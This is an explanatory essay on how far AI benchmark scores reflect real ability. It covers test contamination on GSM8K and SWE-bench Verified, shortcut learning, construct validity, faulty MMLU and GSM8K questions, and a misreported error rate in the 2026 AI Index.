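The cleanest way to check for contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K. People wrote new word problems without AI, other people solved them independently, and the team threw out problems on which the answers differed. Of the 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 made it into the final test, GSM1k. The team kept it private so that it would not end up in training data.

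The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. When people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k, the new test, may be slightly easier.

Even so, some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on them. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and so did Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems properly, even if it has seen some of the test.

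A model whose score dropped hadn't necessarily just memorised answers. Phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

To look for memorisation directly, the team measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K's test questions:

familiarity = (1 ÷ c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The model gives each piece of text, xᵢ, a probability p based on the text before it. The formula adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and divides by the number of characters, c, so that texts of different lengths are comparable. Models with higher results on the GSM8K questions, a sign of familiarity, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops did not have an especially high result. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the questions, but these models showed almost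 no drop.

The AI Index's combined chart includes MATH but not GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues also describe a study by Srivastava and colleagues that turned benchmark problems into templates and filled in new numbers each time. Its results suggest substantial contamination of MATH, including among leading models. This method takes less work than writing a new test, but it tests models only on variations of the same problems.

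### SWE-bench Verified

The strongest recent evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI helped create and that is still on the chart. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks, and many of the tasks were faulty.

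The tasks come from public software projects, so the original repairs are online. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall the task. Each of the three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini recalled one task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

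The audit for faulty tasks covered 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, could not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had serious flaws, such as requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Contamination can matter a great deal on such tasks, because a model that remembers the original repair knows the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software, where the required detail first appeared.

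Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. This is only a rough estimate of the inflation, since some solutions may have been lucky guesses and memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI found that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not publish an estimate of the overall effect.

Two months later, the 2026 AI Index still included SWE-bench Verified in its combined chart, with a score near the human baseline. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI warned that contamination can inflate scores and mentioned accusations that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test data, which Meta disputed. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

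OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### How much of the progress could be contamination?

Models also do well on questions that did not exist when they were trained. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, as Stanford HAI reports. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. A year earlier, Google DeepMind scored 28 points, a silver. The model may have trained on similar olympiad problems, as the human contestants have, but memorised answers cannot explain this result, although six problems are a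 small test.

Contamination is also a poor explanation for the early chart lines, because the organisers of ImageNet, SQuAD and SuperGLUE kept the test answers private. It is a greater concern for MMLU, MATH and SWE-bench Verified, whose questions and answers are public.

On MMLU, the best score rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023, a gain of 42.5 points. Inflation of 8 points, the largest that Zhang and colleagues found using GSM1k, would account for less than a fifth of that gain. The leading models in their study showed little or no inflation, so 8 points may be too high. But MMLU relies more on factual knowledge than GSM8K does, and memorised answers might help more there.

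A few points of inflation matter much more when the question is whether AI has passed the human baseline. Top MMLU scores in 2023 were around 90%, and the baseline is 89.8%, so even one point of inflation could have changed the year in which AI passed it. On GPQA Diamond, the leading model is 11.8 points above the baseline and would still be above it if its score were 8 points lower.

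## Does beating the baseline mean having the ability?

Melanie Mitchell replied to Nature's headline two weeks later in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024). She argued that AI can beat people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" without being better than people at reading comprehension. The benchmark is named for what its makers hoped to test, and Mitchell calls such names a form of "wishful mnemonic".

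Suppose a model scores above the human baseline on SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Anyone who concludes that the model reads better than people is relying on several premises:

1. The people behind the baseline represent people in general.
2. The model found the answers by reading, not from memory or accidental cues.
3. The test covers what people normally mean by reading.
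4. A high score goes with the same other skills in a model as in a person.
5. The lead is too large to come from chance or from errors in the test.

SQuAD's human baseline comes from crowdworkers and changed with the scoring method, so it does not represent people in general well. Memorisation is less of a concern because the organisers kept the test answers private, but models could still use accidental cues in the test to answer correctly.

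### Right answers from accidental cues

Shortcut learning means getting right answers from accidental cues in the test instead of the intended skill. Mitchell gives the example of a system that learned to recognise skin cancer in photographs. One of its important cues was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

The same thing happens in natural language inference, where a system reads one sentence and decides whether a second must be true, might be true or must be false. For a large test called SNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the crowdworkers' sentences without the captions.

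Doing the task properly requires the caption, and guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The classifier got about 67% right without it. On MultiNLI, a similar test with more varied texts, it got about 53%. It had learned patterns in the crowdworkers' writing. For instance, they often used a negative word such as "nobody" to write a false sentence.

Shortcuts explain only part of the systems' success, though. Leading systems of the time scored roughly 85% on all of SNLI and roughly 70% on the questions that the classifier got wrong, which is a large drop but still far above guessing. The drop may even overstate how much the systems relied on shortcuts, since the cues in those questions tend to point to the wrong answer.

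Unlike SNLI, MMLU is on the AI Index's combined chart, and it has shortcuts too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined five MMLU subjects and found that "all of the above" is usually the right answer when it is an option, and that many models favour it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, flagged shortcuts in 9% of MMLU questions. Even if a model got all of those right through shortcuts alone, they would add at most 9 points to its score. That could change the year AI passed the baseline, but it could not explain most of the rise in scores since 2020.

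### How much of reading the tests cover

A SQuAD passage is a single paragraph, and the answers to the questions are words that appear in it. Reading a contract or a novel also involves connecting details that are many pages apart.

Results on harder reading tests are mixed. On LongBench v2, which uses long documents, the best model scored 57.7% and human experts scored 53.7%, according to Stanford HAI. The experts had 15 minutes per question, which may have held them back. Other research described in the same chapter found that models struggled to collect several matching pieces of information from a very long document, a task that Stanford HAI considers straightforward for a person.

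A model can also answer a question about a document from what it already knows, without using the text. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose work Stanford HAI summarises, developed a measure that separates prior knowledge from use of the text. One model that ranked seventh on raw scores ranked first on the new measure. The raw ranking had partly reflected what the models already knew, although the test was meant to assess how they handle long texts.

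### Why a score can mean less for a model than for a person

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Nobody can measure reading ability directly, in the way that one can measure height, so researchers infer it from test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, which in its basic form is:

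score on a test = λ × ability + error

Here λ (lambda) measures how strongly the test depends on the ability. If two tests both depend strongly on reading ability, test-takers who do well on one should usually do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. Scores on either test should be less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

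Researchers estimate these relationships from one group of test-takers, and the results may not hold for another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog taking a written intelligence test. The dog would score zero because it cannot read or write, even though dogs have some intelligence and the test may work well for people.

A language model's exam score is not good evidence that it has the other skills that usually come with that score in a person. Universities use admissions tests because they expect the scores to predict how well students will do later. That works to the extent that knowledge, work habits and general problem-solving go together in people. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also read a clock, so no examiner needs to check. A language model learned in a different way, so its skills may not go together as they do in people.

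The American mathematics contest AIME, one of the lines on the 2026 chart, shows how a model could beat the baseline without having the ability. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A person who can solve these problems can usually solve them with larger numbers too, only more slowly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model's score on such problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

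Exam scores may still be useful for judging models, but someone has to test whether they predict anything else, as researchers have long done for people.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Few benchmark developers do these tests thoroughly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of articles |
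|---|---|
| Defined the ability or behaviour being tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning is disputed. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures describe what the articles contained, and a good test can have a poor write-up, so they do not show that nearly half of all benchmarks are invalid. The reviewers' judgments also varied, with moderate agreement between two reviewers of the same article (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

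In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often there was no such difference.

The team also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions. They compared predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on a separate ability for each benchmark, and scored them on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011. For pairs of reasoning benchmarks, it improved them by 0.016. By this measure, the reasoning tests had no more in common with each other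 than with the knowledge tests.

A benchmark's name can mislead readers about what it measures. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a question which mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. When models were ranked by BBQ accuracy, their order was closer to their order on reasoning tests than on other bias tests.

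Desai and colleagues point out that a single general ability might drive scores on many benchmarks. A model that did well on one test would then probably do well on others, which would support using the scores as a sign of overall strength but would also be a reason not to take the benchmarks' names literally. The study compared models only with one another, so it can't rule out a weakness that all of them share and people do not.

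### Small leads near the top of the scale

In 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra became the first AI model to beat the human baseline on MMLU, scoring 90.04% against 89.8%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the lead of 0.24 percentage points is about 34 questions.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. That is about 900 questions, or 27 times Gemini Ultra's lead. Fourteen experts rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking for unclear wording and for label errors, such as a wrong official answer or two correct options. The estimate adjusts for the size of each subject.

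Chance alone could also account for the lead. A score near 90% on 14,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 points. Varying the prompt has a larger effect, which Stanford HAI puts at around 4% to 5% on MMLU.

Gemini Ultra may still have been above the baseline. The baseline is an estimate based on other exams, so MMLU's faulty questions can lower a model's score without affecting the human figure. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed all the faulty ones would score about 93.5%, or 104% of the baseline on the AI Index chart. Gemini Ultra's measured lead of 0.24 points might have been larger on a corrected test, but it is too small to show whether the model was really ahead.

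In some subjects the errors make scores almost meaningless. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first. The new ranking is not reliable either, because it is based on only 43 questions, so each one is worth more than two percentage points.

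In law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the official answers, because sound reasoning should not lead to a wrong answer that matches the key.

Faulty questions matter more as scores approach the maximum. A model that scores 50% on MMLU misses about 7,000 questions, most of which must be sound, while one that scores 90% misses about 1,400, of which up to 900 could be faulty. As scores rise further, the remaining differences between models depend increasingly on how they handle bad questions.

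Real differences between models also become harder to see. According to Stanford HAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options instead of four. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, before the test was revised and second afterwards.

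### The 42% error rate for GSM8K

The 2026 AI Index gives a much higher error rate for GSM8K than anyone has found for MMLU. Its chapter highlights refer to "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", and the text gives a range from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. The Index cites the study by Truong and colleagues, which did not find this.

Truong and colleagues developed a way to find suspicious questions from the pattern of models' answers. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak models get right, the question may be faulty. For each of nine benchmarks, the team ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked, and reviewers checked the top 50. The result is called Precision@50:

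Precision@50 = faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ÷ 50

This measures how well the method finds faulty questions, not how common they are in the whole test. Similarly, the share of searched suitcases that contain contraband is not the share for all luggage.

The AI Index chart labels its axis "Precision@50", but the text treats the values as error rates. The values also seem wrong. With 50 questions, every percentage must be even, yet the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. In the original chart, the number beside each bar is a count of faulty questions, as the study team's post for the Stanford AI Lab confirms. The highest precision in the study was 84%, or 42 out of 50. The AI Index team almost certainly copied the count of 42 and added a percent sign.

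GSM8K's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues cite a rate of about 5% from earlier work, but they also use a list that marks 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. Their reviewer found 16 more, which would bring the total to 10.4%.

A separate check of the first 100 questions found about 30 invalid ones, but roughly 28 of those were invalid because of grading problems. In one case, the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". The other two or so were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Such grading problems make models look worse than they are, and better grading software can fix them without changing the questions.

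Four months before the AI Index came out, Stanford HAI had described the study more accurately in *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), which put the share of invalid items at up to one in twenty and quoted Truong explaining that the 84% applied to flagged questions.

### Evidence that the abilities are real

The institute has also been open about the limits of benchmarks in general. On the day the 2023 edition came out, Vanessa Parli, a member of the AI Index steering committee, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but gave wrong answers and was hard to work with in practice. The 2026 chapter has a subsection on the problems of benchmarking, with a warning that even technically valid scores do not always translate into practical usefulness.

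Still, the criticisms leave much of the progress unexplained. Shortcuts and faulty questions are specific to a test, so scores that depended mainly on them should fall sharply on a well-made replacement and stay low. When MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU's four options with ten, accuracy typically fell by 16% to 33%. But by early 2026, the 15 leading models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

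Developers may have trained their models with these new tests in mind, and MMLU-Pro is still multiple choice. The success rate on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. That gain is harder to dismiss, because an agent has to complete tasks on a real computer rather than choose from a list of answers.

Some results need no human baseline. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, one of the two systems behind its silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had solved the hardest of that year's six problems, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

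Most objections to benchmark scores do not apply to AlphaProof's result. The problems were new, so it could not have memorised the solutions, and whether a proof is correct does not depend on whether the human baseline came from crowdworkers or experts. The result shows mathematical ability well beyond what the MATH benchmark was built to test. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof may not have been able to start from the ordinary wording.

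### Clocks and household tasks

A model's ability in mathematics is a poor predictor of how well it will do at other tasks. Stanford HAI calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Its main example is that AI won Olympiad gold in 2025, while the best model read only about half of a set of analog clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people.

Models also learn less from video than people do. Video-MMMU tests people and models before and after they watch an educational video. Human experts gained 33.1 percentage points. The best model, GPT-4o, gained 15.6, and about a third of the models did worse afterwards.

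According to the same chapter, robots succeeded in 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success at household tasks depends on hardware and motor control as well as intelligence, so they are not a fair test of a language model. The 12% figure is still relevant to Nature's claim about "basic tasks", since most people would count tidying a room as one.

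These scores date from early 2026 or before, so they do not cover models released later that year. The clock score in particular could be out of date, because reading a clock needs no new hardware and developers can easily generate training images.
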